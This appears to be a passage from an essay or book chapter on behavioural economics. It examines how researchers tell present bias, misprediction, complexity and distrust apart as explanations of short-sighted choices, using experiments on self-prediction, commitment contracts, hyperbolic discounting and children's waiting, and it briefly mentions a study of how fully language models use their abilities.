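Suppose a woman will choose next Tuesday between exercising and watching television. Today a researcher lets her attach a dollar to one of the two. She gets the dollar only if she chooses that option on Tuesday. If she attaches it to exercise every week and then always watches television, she keeps giving up a dollar she could have had by attaching it to television. The simplest explanation is that she expected to exercise.

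This inference depends on two conditions. The dollar must be too small to change what she does on Tuesday, which a researcher can check by observing her with and without it. She must also prefer to attach the dollar to an option she will choose rather than one she will refuse. Kőszegi and Rabin know of no preferences that violate the second condition, and Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation preferences satisfy it. If the woman would also rather have only exercise available, Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she wants to exercise and overestimates her self-control. The bet does not show whether she is present-biased or finds resisting temptation unpleasant.

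The method fails when a person's choice is partly random. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who watches television three-quarters of the time and still bets that she will exercise. She loses money, but she may accept the loss knowingly because the bet gives her a reason to exercise.

For example, suppose exercise brings a later benefit of 100, and its unpleasantness on any evening is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 130. With a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, she exercises when the unpleasantness is below 70, which is on a quarter of evenings. Today, she would like to exercise on later evenings whenever it is below 100. If a dollar is worth 1 unit to her on the evening she receives it, her two possible bets compare as follows.

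| Dollar attached to | Chance of winning it | Effect on her exercise | Value to her today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 76% | Skips it when the unpleasantness is between 69 and 70 | 0.76 − 0.38 = 0.38 |
| Exercise | 26% | Also does it when the unpleasantness is between 70 and 71 | 0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63 |

Each bet changes what she does on only one evening in 80. On that evening, exercising is better than not exercising by about 30 units, by today's standard, so the effect is worth almost 0.4 units on average. She therefore bets on exercise although she correctly expects to lose. (The values in the table leave out β, which today reduces all values from Tuesday on by the same proportion.) A smaller bet would not help much, because the winnings and the incentive shrink together. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have not found a way to learn people's beliefs in such cases.

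Some mistaken bets are harder to explain as incentives people set for themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person who bets on whether she will later choose an appetizer or an entrée. If she is hungry today, she bets on the entrée, and if she is full, she bets on the appetizer. But her choice will depend only on how hungry she is when she makes it. A desire for self-control would not explain this pattern, because today's hunger has no bearing on which meal she should want to eat later. She seems to be projecting her present state into the future, an error that economists call projection bias.

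According to Cerrone and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues (2019) propose comparing a person's freedom to choose later with a lottery that has the same odds as her past choices. If the woman exercises on a quarter of evenings, she could either keep her choice or accept a lottery that gives her exercise with a 25 per cent chance and television otherwise. A person who foresees her choices correctly should be indifferent between the two, and one who prefers to keep her choice may expect to exercise more often than she does. The comparison works best if the evenings are alike. If some are much harder than others, she has a good reason to keep the choice, because she can then exercise on the easy ones.

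Most experimenters have used a simpler method, asking people to predict their choices and paying them a little for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages over seven weeks. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for immediate work than for any later date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83.

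The participants foresaw little of this. The estimates in an earlier abstract of the same paper imply that they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 would then expect it to be about 0.97 or 0.98 when the time came.

A reward for accuracy raises the same difficulty as the bet, because a person could predict hard work to give herself a reason to do it. Augenblick and Rabin varied the reward at random from 0.25 to 8.25 dollars and, according to Cerrone and colleagues, found no evidence that larger rewards changed people's predictions or later decisions. This also makes it less likely that people predicted hard work only because they enjoyed thinking of themselves as diligent, since a larger reward would have made an inaccurate prediction more expensive.

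Cerrone and colleagues found more foresight. Their participants chose 14 per cent less typing for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a gap of about 10 per cent. Their estimated β was 0.70 to 0.79, while the β they expected was 0.80 to 0.88. About three-quarters of participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias. In the simpler analysis of averages, though, the difference between the actual and predicted gaps was small enough to be due to chance, so that analysis does not show that people were naive at all.

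The two studies are hard to reconcile. Augenblick and Rabin assumed that people are equally biased about work and money, but when Cerrone and colleagues applied that assumption to their own data, it made participants look more aware of their bias. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded people of their predictions before the final choice, which should have encouraged them to stick to those predictions. If anything, both differences would have made participants in the earlier study look less naive. The disagreement may come from the length of the studies or from who took part, but we can't tell from these experiments. In both studies, the average person underestimated how much they would change their mind.

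Two further findings suggest how someone like the saver can remain naive for years. Fedyk (2024), according to Cerrone and colleagues, found that participants anticipated other people's present bias better than their own, so ignorance of procrastination doesn't fully explain their naivety. Sial and colleagues (2023) found that people who overstated their past gym attendance were less aware of their inconsistency. Similarly, if the saver remembers her occasional good months better than her usual ones, her memory gives her less reason to doubt her promise than her bank records would.

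People also seem to mispredict their own behaviour when more money is at stake. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the contracts and visits of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 per visit.

Members may choose a flat fee as a deliberate commitment, since it makes each further visit free, but that would not explain why they were slow to cancel. Members on a monthly contract were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a full year, although they were paying extra for the right to cancel each month. DellaVigna and Malmendier thought the leading explanations were that people overestimate their future self-control or their future efficiency. The second need not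 involve weakness of will, since a member may know exactly how lazy she is and still wrongly expect her evenings to be free.

The economist Matthew Gibson tested this kind of optimism against present bias by looking at how people respond to information about their own past choices. He concludes that present bias alone cannot explain the inconsistency in his experiment, and that optimism fits the results. He also suggests that showing people their own record can reduce procrastination. One could test this on the saver by sending her a list of her past promises and deposits.

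People's wrong predictions of their own behaviour are the clearest sign of error in these experiments. Someone whose goals favour the present need not deceive herself about it, and Gul and Pesendorfer's agent knows in the morning what she will do at night. Limited foresight would lead to some wrong predictions, but an agent who used her evidence well should make fewer as she gained experience. After weeks of the same typing, she should not still expect to work harder than she does.

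As with the naive saver, though, the error is in people's beliefs about themselves. If a woman predicts that she will do 30 tasks and does 27, the difference does not show which number would have served her goals better.

### Whether people bind themselves

Researchers have often treated demand for commitment, the wish to restrict one's own later choices, as evidence that people know they have a self-control problem.

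Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked up their money until they reached a date or savings target of their choice, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. Halevy notes that 28 per cent of the people surveyed in the study showed present bias in hypothetical questions about money, and that this was correlated with opening an account. In the original study, however, the correlation held only for women.

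The account suits someone who fears her own weakness, but she might also want it for protection against other people, since locked savings give her a good reason to refuse when a brother-in-law asks for a loan. The correlation with present bias is evidence for the first motive, though hypothetical questions asked in one sitting measure present bias badly, as Halevy's students showed.

Augenblick and colleagues measured changes of mind directly and then offered the same people a way to commit. In week 4 of their study, participants chose whether their advance decision about the work would have a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of counting. When neither option cost anything, 59 per cent chose the 90 per cent chance, but hardly anyone was willing to pay for it.

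With a sample of 80, the 59 per cent who chose commitment is close enough to half that people could have been choosing at random. The better evidence is that those who had cut their planned work in the earlier weeks tended to choose commitment, while the others did not. The low price people would pay for commitment is less surprising given that the earlier and later decisions differed by only about 9 per cent on average, so being held to the earlier one would have changed little for most people.

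For two decades, the best-known evidence that people bind themselves came from Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). It reported that many people set themselves deadlines with penalties, that these helped somewhat, and that evenly spaced deadlines imposed by others helped more. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. According to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, the journal could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and both authors agreed to the retraction. Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had published what they described as evidence of fraud in the data from one of the paper's studies, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026).

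The retraction followed a failed replication by Hyndman and Bisin (2025), *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*. They asked 120 people to find the mistakes in three long, nonsensical texts within three weeks. Participants earned 20 cents for each mistake they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. One group had only the final deadline, another had evenly spaced deadlines, and the third could set its own. The deadlines made almost no difference to how many mistakes people found, how late they were or how much they earned.

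Even so, most people who could bind themselves did. According to the 2024 draft of the replication, 37 of the 40 people in the third group set deadlines for the first two texts, although missing a deadline could only cost them money. Across the three groups, 51 people never submitted even the first text. Submitting all three without doing any work took about 30 clicks and would have earned them a further $5. Hyndman and Bisin suggest that some of these people may have meant to come back later and never did, as a naive agent would.

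The self-set deadlines also varied for no obvious reason. People who attended a session on a Friday set their first deadline an average of 12.6 days before the final one, while those who attended on a Tuesday set it 4.7 days before, although the same staff followed the same procedure. With about 20 people in each session, the gap may partly be due to who happened to attend. But the day of the week should not affect how much restraint a person needs, so the gap gives some reason to doubt that people set their deadlines by carefully assessing their own weakness.

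Heidhues and Strack point out that counting self-set deadlines tends to understate how many people know they are present-biased, because an agent who follows the β formula never wants an earlier deadline if her days are alike.

Carrera and colleagues (2022) asked whether demand for commitment might largely be noise and misunderstanding. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for not exercising often enough. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted also took a contract that penalised them for going to the gym too often.

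It is hard to see what goal would make someone want both kinds of contract. A woman might find it useful to bind herself to go more, or in unusual circumstances to go less, but she is unlikely to need both over the same period. More plausibly, many people were unsure what the contracts were worth to them, or liked the sound of a contract offered by a researcher. Whether people accepted one was also only weakly related to how inconsistent they were or thought they were.

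Carrera and colleagues then gave some members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency. Cerrone and colleagues report that this reduced demand for the contract, although it should have increased demand if people bind themselves because they know their weakness. The reason may be that people who overestimate their self-control expect a small penalty to get them to exercise. Once they realise that they may stay at home anyway, they see the contract as a way to lose money.

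These results make demand for commitment weaker evidence that people foresee that they will change their minds, but it is still some evidence. In Augenblick and colleagues' study, people who had cut back their planned work were more likely to choose commitment, which would not be expected if the choice were meaningless. A researcher can learn more from who accepts a commitment, and whether the same person would accept its opposite, than from how many people accept it.

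Even when an agent has thought carefully about binding herself, her wish to do so does not show that she would otherwise make a mistake. She may be trying to prevent a later choice that she regards as an error. But her present goals may instead conflict with her later ones, so that binding herself serves the present goals at the expense of the later ones. Or she may expect to resist a temptation but want to avoid the struggle, as some participants in Toussaert's experiment did.

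A lack of demand for commitment is just as ambiguous. The saver may turn down a locked account because she expects to save without it, because she is content to spend her pay, or because she worries that she couldn't pay for a new boiler with her money locked away. On Gabaix and Laibson's account of noisy foresight, she should keep her options open because she will know more later. Gibson's optimist would turn the account down because she expects next month to be easier.

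Asking the saver to predict what she will do would separate some of these cases. If she predicts that she will save next month and then spends her pay, she has misjudged either herself or the month ahead. If she correctly predicts that she will spend it, she is not naive, and her refusal could mean that she is content or that she values the flexibility more than the extra savings.

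## Whether behaviour shifts with stakes, simplicity and trust

An observer can change one of the saver's circumstances and see whether she starts to save, rather than rely on her predictions. If she spends because she doubts that her pension fund will pay, she should save more once the fund has proved reliable. If she finds the decision too complicated, simplifying it should help. If she cares little about her old age, neither change should make much difference, though a large enough reward for saving would.

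Such an experiment is informative only if the rival explanations predict different results and nothing else changes at the same time. Both conditions are hard to meet. Almost anyone would save for a big enough bonus, whichever explanation is right, and an employer who shortens the enrolment form also reminds people that the pension exists. If a change makes no difference, it may have been too small.

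### Raising the stakes

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to apply the economist's distinction between preferences, which are what a person wants, and constraints, which limit what she can do. A paralysed man stays in his chair because of a constraint. An alcoholic, in Caplan's view, drinks because of a preference, though an unusual one. In doubtful cases, the test is whether a change in incentives alone would change the behaviour. If a drinker stops when someone points a gun at him, he could have stopped all along and preferred not to. If he keeps drinking even then, he very probably can't stop.

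He thinks that much weaker incentives are usually enough. He cites studies in which people's use of hard drugs fell when the price rose, and programmes in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs abstained in return for moderate payments. This is good evidence against the idea that such people cannot help what they do. If a modest bonus gets the saver to save, she was probably not one of the people Hare describes as unable to act on their judgement.

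It is much weaker evidence that spending serves her goals, because almost all agents respond to incentives. Suppose, as before, that by saving she gives up 80 units of enjoyment today and gains 100 in old age, thirty years from now. The table shows how large a bonus she would need, depending on why she undervalues the 100 and when she would enjoy the bonus.

| Why she undervalues the 100 | Value of saving to her today | Bonus needed if she enjoys it today | Bonus needed if she enjoys it in old age |
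|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 | −10 | just over 10 | just over 14 |
| A 30 per cent chance that the fund never pays | −10 | just over 10 | just over 14 |
| Constant discounting of a tenth per year | −76 | about 76 | nearly 1,800 |

All three savers would comply if threatened with a gun, so the threat can't distinguish between them. Comparing a saver's responses to the two bonuses is more informative, because it shows how much weight the saver gives a later benefit. But the result is the same for the biased saver and the one who distrusts the fund.

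Scott Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, objects that the test would turn many physical illnesses into preferences. His *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) compares two people who call in sick, can't concentrate and lie in bed after work. One has depression and an attention disorder, and the other has the flu. In Caplan's reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he says that the flu is also a constraint, because it reduces the weight he can lift. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answers that nobody minds having the flu for that reason. He adds three more cases:

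- Shingles can cause severe itching without a visible rash. When he had it, he scratched himself constantly, but at gunpoint he would have sat on his hands.
- Someone with a chest infection could probably stop coughing if her life depended on it.
- Someone with a migraine would leave her dark bedroom for a bright, noisy room if the alternative were being shot.

Under the test, shingles would just be a new preference for scratching. Alexander thinks we need to distinguish goals, which are preferences a person endorses, from urges, which are preferences she would rather not have. In his simplified model, the brain acts on whichever goal or urge is strongest. He imagines a version of Caplan who wants to work hard and look after his family but has genes and anxiety that make him want to drink.

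| What changes | Strength of the goal of sobriety | Strength of the urge to drink | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes a drug against alcoholism and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| A therapist has him picture his family, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads Ainslie on how to group his choices | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
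| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

Like the gun, the boss's threat and the $20,000 gave him more reason not to drink. In this example, sobriety was his goal throughout, even when he drank. Someone who knew only that incentives made him stop could not tell whether he endorsed his preference for drinking or his preference for sobriety.

Caplan replies that people often wish they had different preferences, and that this doesn't make them ill. Alexander accepts that his distinction can't define illness by itself. For example, a woman of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a model has an unwelcome urge to eat, but her appetite isn't a disease. This limitation matters less for explaining short-sighted behaviour, because someone can fail to pursue a goal without being ill.

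Alexander and Caplan disagree more sharply about people who relapse. Alexander describes a typical alcoholic who goes to meetings three times a week for three years, drinks heavily after one very bad day, attempts suicide from shame and, once he has recovered, goes back to the meetings. A steady preference for drink would not explain three years of meetings, which seem far too much trouble for a pretence. Caplan answers that people can feel torn and remorseful about things they freely chose. He had conceded in his original article that a model of conflicting selves might fit a moderate drug user who "wants to quit", though not an addict who only wants to be left alone.

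He has since added that if such models mattered much in practice, stickK, a website where people can stake money on keeping their resolutions, would be a technology giant. That inference is doubtful, because people might avoid such commitments either because their preferences are steady or because they naively expect to keep their resolutions without help.

Caplan and Alexander assume that people act on their strongest desire. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, rejects this. He thinks that habits, distractions and cravings lead to action by default unless a person suppresses them, and that people have a limited ability to do so. In one laboratory task, participants press a button whenever they see a letter, unless the letter is X. Since about nine letters in ten are not X, pressing becomes a habit that they have to suppress when an X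 appears. Pressing the button at an X therefore doesn't show that a participant wanted to press it.

On this view, the test is poorly suited to finding the limits of control, because they often show only over weeks or months. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder can resist any single urge to wash her hands. But the urges may come hundreds of times a day, and resisting them all is unpleasant and leaves her little attention for anything else. Sripada thinks that someone with an attention disorder also resists most distractions, but that a few failures are enough to spoil a long project.

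To see how this could apply to the saver, suppose she meets 200 temptations to spend in a month and resists each one 99 per cent of the time (the numbers are invented). She gives in twice a month on average, and gets through a whole month without a lapse only about 13 per cent of the time. If a threat made her resist one of those temptations, that would show only that she could resist that one.

The payment programmes that Caplan cites partly answer this objection, since staying off drugs for money takes longer than obeying a gunman. But a programme that regularly tests people and pays them for each clean result also reminds them of their goal, so it does more than raise the stakes. Sripada's account also fits some short-sighted acts better than others. Buying shoes on the way home might be a failure to suppress an impulse, but dinner at a restaurant the saver booked a week earlier is harder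 to explain that way.

Sripada also asks why so many people seek demanding treatment for behaviour they supposedly prefer. If a patient with an attention disorder most wants variety and distraction, it is puzzling that she works with a therapist for months to get rid of them. A wish to avoid other people's disapproval doesn't explain it, because if that mattered more to her than distraction, she could stop being distracted without treatment. In Sripada's view, Caplan's suggestion that she has a preference about her preferences doesn't help either. Either her preference for distraction is stronger and she has no reason to go to the clinic, or her wish to change is stronger and distraction is not what she most prefers.

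This argument does not account for preference reversals. A present-biased patient may go to therapy because she wants to be well organised next week, yet prefer distraction when that week comes. Her attendance rules out a steady preference for distraction, but what she wants at different times may still conflict.

If someone changes her behaviour in response to a threat or a bonus, she was able to act differently on that occasion. It doesn't follow that her usual behaviour serves her goals, or that she could have kept up the change for a year.

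### Making the choice simpler

The value people say they place on delayed money tends to fall along a hyperbola as the delay grows, which many economists have explained by a taste for immediate rewards. But working out what a delayed payment is worth is also hard, and people who struggle with it may not adjust their answers enough when the delay gets longer.

To separate these explanations, Enke, Graeber and Oprea gave 500 people similar problems with and without a delay in *Complexity and Time* (*Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2025). In the problems with a delay, participants chose between, say, $50 in twelve months and various smaller payments sooner. In the others, they chose between smaller sums and "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4 per cent. The experimenters paid any winnings from the shrinking problems immediately, so participants had no reason to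 be impatient. Fifty dollars shrunk twelve times is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, and anyone who valued it differently risked losing money.

In the task without delays, participants undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. In the task with real delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. The corresponding fall without delays was 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as large. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β formula to the task without delays, they got a β of 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of present bias.

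People who undervalued shrunken payments also tended to undervalue delayed ones, with a correlation of 0.34. Other researchers have found a correlation about as high when the same people answered identical questions about delay several months apart. This suggests the two tasks share a source of error. However, the delayed payments in this experiment were hypothetical. That allowed Enke and colleagues to ask about delays of up to seven years, but it gave participants little reason to answer carefully.

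They therefore ran another experiment in which 500 people could win food-delivery vouchers that were valid only for a certain week. They also asked 645 people to make choices about hypothetical money and say how sure they were of each one. In the money experiment, people expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions, and when the same list of choices came up twice, they answered it differently 60 per cent of the time. Among decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency, the discount rate fell with delay only a tenth as much as among the rest. Uncertain and inconsistent people looked more hyperbolic in the voucher experiment too.

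Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because people who answer confidently and consistently may differ in other ways, such as their experience with interest rates. An experiment that made the task harder provides better evidence of cause. Enke and colleagues showed 302 people either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic problems, so that $40 became "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and gave them 25 seconds to answer. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 per cent, and people's discounting became more hyperbolic.

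People became more patient when both payments were moved several months into the future, as present bias predicts. Their implied annual discount rates fell by three to four points across the experiments with real or hypothetical delays. This effect is the most relevant one to the saver, and it did not come from complexity. In the task without delays, the equivalent change made people's answers look less patient. People who doubted their answers showed no more of this bias than those who didn't, and harder problems did not increase it. The effect was much smaller than estimates of β based on the shape of the discount curve would suggest. Participants also answered all the questions in one sitting, so it doesn't show that anyone would change her mind later. But it resembles the saver's preference for starting next month, and these experiments give no reason to think that a simpler decision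 would remove it.

If people's answers partly reflect difficulty, they should also depend on how a researcher asks the question. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a model in which people who find two options hard to compare give answers too close to the middle of the range. When they are asked what sum today is as good as a later payment, they undervalue early payments and overvalue distant ones, so they look hyperbolic. When they are asked what delay would make a larger payment only as good as a fixed sum today, the model predicts the opposite pattern. Someone who really discounts hyperbolically would look more hyperbolic than she is in the first task and less hyperbolic than she is in the second. These results come from simulations, and Shubatt and Yang do not claim that complexity explains all hyperbolic discounting.

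How people respond to advice can also help show whether they are making mistakes by their own standards. Enke and Graeber (2021) report that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow an expert's advice to be more patient. Someone who simply preferred the sooner payment would have had less reason to follow it. The difficulty also seems more general than the one in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where distant pleasures are hard to imagine. People made similar mistakes when nothing was distant and they only had to combine an amount with a number of steps.

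Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried a more direct way of separating language models' abilities from their use of them. They measured how well models did the parts of a task, such as estimating the heights of blocks from noisy measurements and planning how to stack them. From this they calculated how well each model should do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities, and compared that with its actual performance. Most models fell short, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. A shortfall might mean that a model doesn't fully direct its abilities towards the goal it was given, or that combining the parts requires a further ability that the separate tests missed. The study used models available by early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

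### Giving people reason to trust

A child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two may lack self-control, or she may doubt that the second will come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested the effect of doubt in *Rational Snacking*, a study of 28 children aged three to five. Each child began an art project with poor materials, and an experimenter twice offered to fetch something better, first art supplies and then stickers. She brought half the children what she had promised, but returned to the others empty-handed and apologised. She then gave each child a marshmallow and promised a second one if the child waited for her to return, which would be fifteen minutes later.

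Children who had found the experimenter reliable waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full fifteen minutes. Those who had found her unreliable waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and only 1 of the 14 lasted. Both groups had the same marshmallow and had already waited twice for something better. With so few children, the size of the difference is uncertain, but two broken promises were apparently enough to make most of the second group look impulsive. Distrust can't fully explain why children gave in, since 5 of those with a reliable experimenter also did.

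The children who got nothing better may also have been disappointed or upset, which could have made waiting harder. In a later experiment reported in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, some three- and four-year-olds saw commitments fail with a bad outcome, and others saw them fail with a good one. Children in a baseline group waited an average of 12 minutes and 14 seconds for a second marshmallow. The average was 8 minutes and 55 seconds when failed commitments had ended badly, and 6 minutes and 34 seconds when they had ended well. A bad mood would not easily explain the shorter waits after good outcomes. Four-year-olds waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds, which may reflect greater self-control or a better understanding of the offer.

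Trust also affects waiting when the reward depends on another child. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025), five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. Waiting helped each child only if the partner waited too, so it made sense to give up sooner when the partner seemed unreliable.

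An employer could try something similar with the saver by letting her withdraw a small sum from her pension after a year, to show that the fund pays out. If she then saved more, distrust might have been holding her back, or she might be reassured that she could use the money in an emergency, such as to replace a boiler. To tell these explanations apart, the employer would have to show her that the fund pays other people on time without giving her access to her own money.

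### Changing the format of the task

Gabaix and Laibson point out that monkeys look far more patient when searching for food than when making a standard choice between delayed rewards. Blanchard and Hayden (2015) found this difference in four rhesus monkeys that each did both tasks, mixed together.

An earlier experiment by Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), reported in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, suggests one reason. It tested whether monkeys take into account the pause that follows the smaller, sooner reward in the standard task. This pause makes every round last equally long. Without it, a monkey could get more juice overall by taking small rewards quickly and moving on to the next round.

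Suppose that a monkey can have 2 drops of juice after 2 seconds or 3 drops after 6 seconds, and that each round lasts 10 seconds. The larger reward gives more juice per second, 0.3 drops against 0.2. But if the monkey ignores the pause between the reward and the next round, the smaller reward seems to bring 1 drop per second and the larger only 0.5. It will choose the smaller one even if it wants as much juice as possible and doesn't discount later rewards. If both rewards come 10 seconds later, with the pauses unchanged, the smaller seems to bring 0.17 drops per second and the larger 0.19, so the monkey switches to the larger. A preference reversal in an animal may therefore come from ignoring the pauses.

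Blanchard and colleagues found that their monkeys took some account of the pauses but greatly underestimated them. When the experimenters made the pauses easier to notice, the monkeys chose the larger reward more often. The monkeys therefore seemed impatient at least partly because they did not see what their choices led to. This result does not easily extend to the saver. Blanchard and colleagues think that the standard tasks for humans and animals measure unrelated mental processes. Researchers can tell human participants what will happen after each choice, whereas a monkey has to learn it by experience.

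### Errors in both directions

A person who gives too little weight to the future (a low β) should take too much pleasure now, whatever the trade-off between present and future. If she sometimes takes too little, a low β cannot be the whole explanation. In *Future–present relationship insensitivity*, Wei and Hsee (2023) set out to show that people make both mistakes.

In their first experiment, 278 people looked at pictures of flowers and cockroaches, and found only the flowers pleasant. Some participants chose whether each of their first 12 pictures showed flowers or cockroaches. The second phase reversed the proportions, so someone who had chosen a quarter flowers then saw three-quarters flowers. Each participant completed both phases twice, once with 36 pictures in the second phase and once with 4. The instructions told them to choose whatever would make them happiest over both phases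 together.

| Pictures in the second phase | Flowers lost later for each flower now | Choice that gives the most flowers overall | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 0 flowers out of 12 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 12 flowers out of 12 | 7.1 |

When the second phase was long, people chose too many flowers at first, as someone who gives little weight to the future might. But a person who cares only about the number of flowers should take one now and lose three later only if she gives later flowers less than a third of the weight of present ones. When the second phase was short, she should have refused a flower now only if she gave later flowers more than three times the weight of present ones. No single weight fits the average choices in both cases, and it would be strange to discount so steeply over a few minutes.

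Wei and Hsee also assigned some participants the choice that gave the most flowers. These participants rated their feelings after each picture at about 3.8 out of 5 on average, whether the second phase was long or short. Those who chose for themselves averaged 3.5 when it was long and 3.3 when it was short. A third group saw the same mixture of pictures as the free choosers without having to choose, and felt no better, so the burden of choosing did not explain the lower ratings.

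People erred even further towards prudence in an experiment with 200 participants that used short tasks instead of single pictures. The pleasant tasks were watching videos of landscapes and pets, and the unpleasant ones were comparing pictures of things such as rubbish bins. When the first phase had six tasks and the second only three, the best choice was to do six pleasant tasks in the first phase. People chose 1.75 on average, and 94 per cent chose fewer than six. Again, those assigned the best choice were happier, both during the tasks and when looking back.

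Participants may have had other aims, such as variety or getting the unpleasant part over with. Someone who wants to end on a pleasant note has a reason to look at cockroaches first even when the second phase is short. Wei and Hsee tested whether people had chosen as they meant to by asking some of the 281 participants in another experiment to think for ten seconds about what would make them happiest. When the second phase was longer, these people chose 0.96 flowers out of 4 at first, compared with 1.52 without the prompt. When it was shorter, they chose 9.66 out of 12, compared with 8.21. The prompt reduced both errors. It also reminded people how long each phase was, and they may have guessed the expected answer from that, but it contained no information they had not already read. If they had wanted variety for its own sake, it's less clear why ten seconds of thought would make them want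 less of it.

Wei and Hsee conclude that people know how the present and the future compare in importance but don't use this knowledge enough when they choose. A rule such as "work before play" could have a similar effect. It would help when a present sacrifice brings a large later benefit, but it would make people too prudent when the benefit is small. Ainslie's theory allows for such rules, and O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated agent sometimes does an unpleasant task too early to prevent a worse delay. Excessive prudence is therefore compatible with present bias if the person is also using a strategy against it. The experiments report averages, so they don't show how many individuals erred in both directions.

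Excessive prudence occurs outside the laboratory too. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in 2006 that people's regret about choosing pleasure over duty tended to fade with time, while their regret about missing pleasures grew. Such regret is weak evidence that the earlier choice was a mistake, because the work is over by the time someone wishes she had gone to the party. Seeing the saver act too prudently at the time would be stronger evidence. If she spends her pay every month but also leaves most of her holiday allowance unused and keeps good wine until it spoils, a low β does not explain how she treats the future.

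## Which of two conflicting choices speaks for the agent

Someone who plans to save money and then spends it has made two conflicting choices. Anyone who calls the spending a mistake assumes that the plan reflects the person's goals better than the spending does. That is often plausible, but people can also plan badly and then choose well when the time comes.

### The birth plan

The pregnant woman in Kőszegi and Rabin's example plans to give birth without anaesthetic but asks for it in labour, either because she underestimated the pain or because her self-control failed. Underestimating the pain would be projection bias, like that of a diner who plans a later meal based on today's hunger. A midwife who held her to her plan would help her if her self-control had failed, but would make her suffer for nothing if she had misjudged the pain.

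The two cases can look the same. Suppose, to use an invented number, going without anaesthetic will later give her 100 units of satisfaction.

- If her self-control fails, the pain is 80, as she expected, and her β is 0.7. Beforehand, going without is worth 0.7 × (100 − 80) = 14 to her. In labour, it is worth 0.7 × 100 − 80 = −10.
- If she misjudges the pain, her β is 1 and the pain is 120, but she imagines it as 80 whenever she is not feeling it. Beforehand, going without seems worth 100 − 80 = 20. In labour, it is worth 100 − 120 = −20.

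The case for her later choice is stronger than the case for her plan. If she misjudged the pain, she would not have made the plan had she known what labour was like. If instead she has a β of 0.7, she knew all the facts both times, and to say that she should have kept to her plan, we have to assume that the 0.7 is a fault and not part of what she values.

Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can separate such explanations by finding predictions on which the explanations differ. In this example, they differ on what the woman would say if someone asked her during labour what she would want at another birth several years away. If her self-control has failed, she still values going without anaesthetic next time at 14. If she had misjudged the pain, she now knows that it is 120 and wants anaesthetic next time too.

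| Time and subject of the question | Her self-control fails | She misjudges the pain |
|---|---|---|
| A month before, about this birth | No anaesthetic | No anaesthetic |
| In labour, about this birth | Anaesthetic | Anaesthetic |
| A month later, looking back | Wishes she had gone without | Wishes she had gone without |
| In labour, about a birth years away | No anaesthetic | Anaesthetic |

(The answers a month later assume that she underestimates past pain as much as future pain.)

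Few women in labour would answer such a question carefully, but we can ask the saver a similar one. On payday, with money in her account and the restaurant across the street, she promises to start saving next month. If she had planned to save only because she forgot how much she enjoys eating out, she should remember on payday and stop promising. She keeps promising, so she probably hasn't misjudged how much she enjoys the dinners. Her promise is better evidence of this if she makes it before dinner than after.

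### Calm judgement, experience and regret

People often settle such conflicts by favouring the choice someone made when calm, the one she made with full experience, or the one she regrets less. None of these tests shows which of the two explanations of the birth plan is true. Under either explanation, the woman goes without anaesthetic if we trust her judgement when she is calm or looking back, and has it if we trust her judgement when she is in pain.

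The choice people make when calm has some intuitive support. The economist Richard Thaler describes putting out a bowl of cashews before dinner. His guests ate half of it in five minutes, he hid the bowl to save their appetites, and everyone was happy. Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, points out that someone who equates preferences with choices cannot explain why the guests were happy, because Thaler took away what they were choosing.

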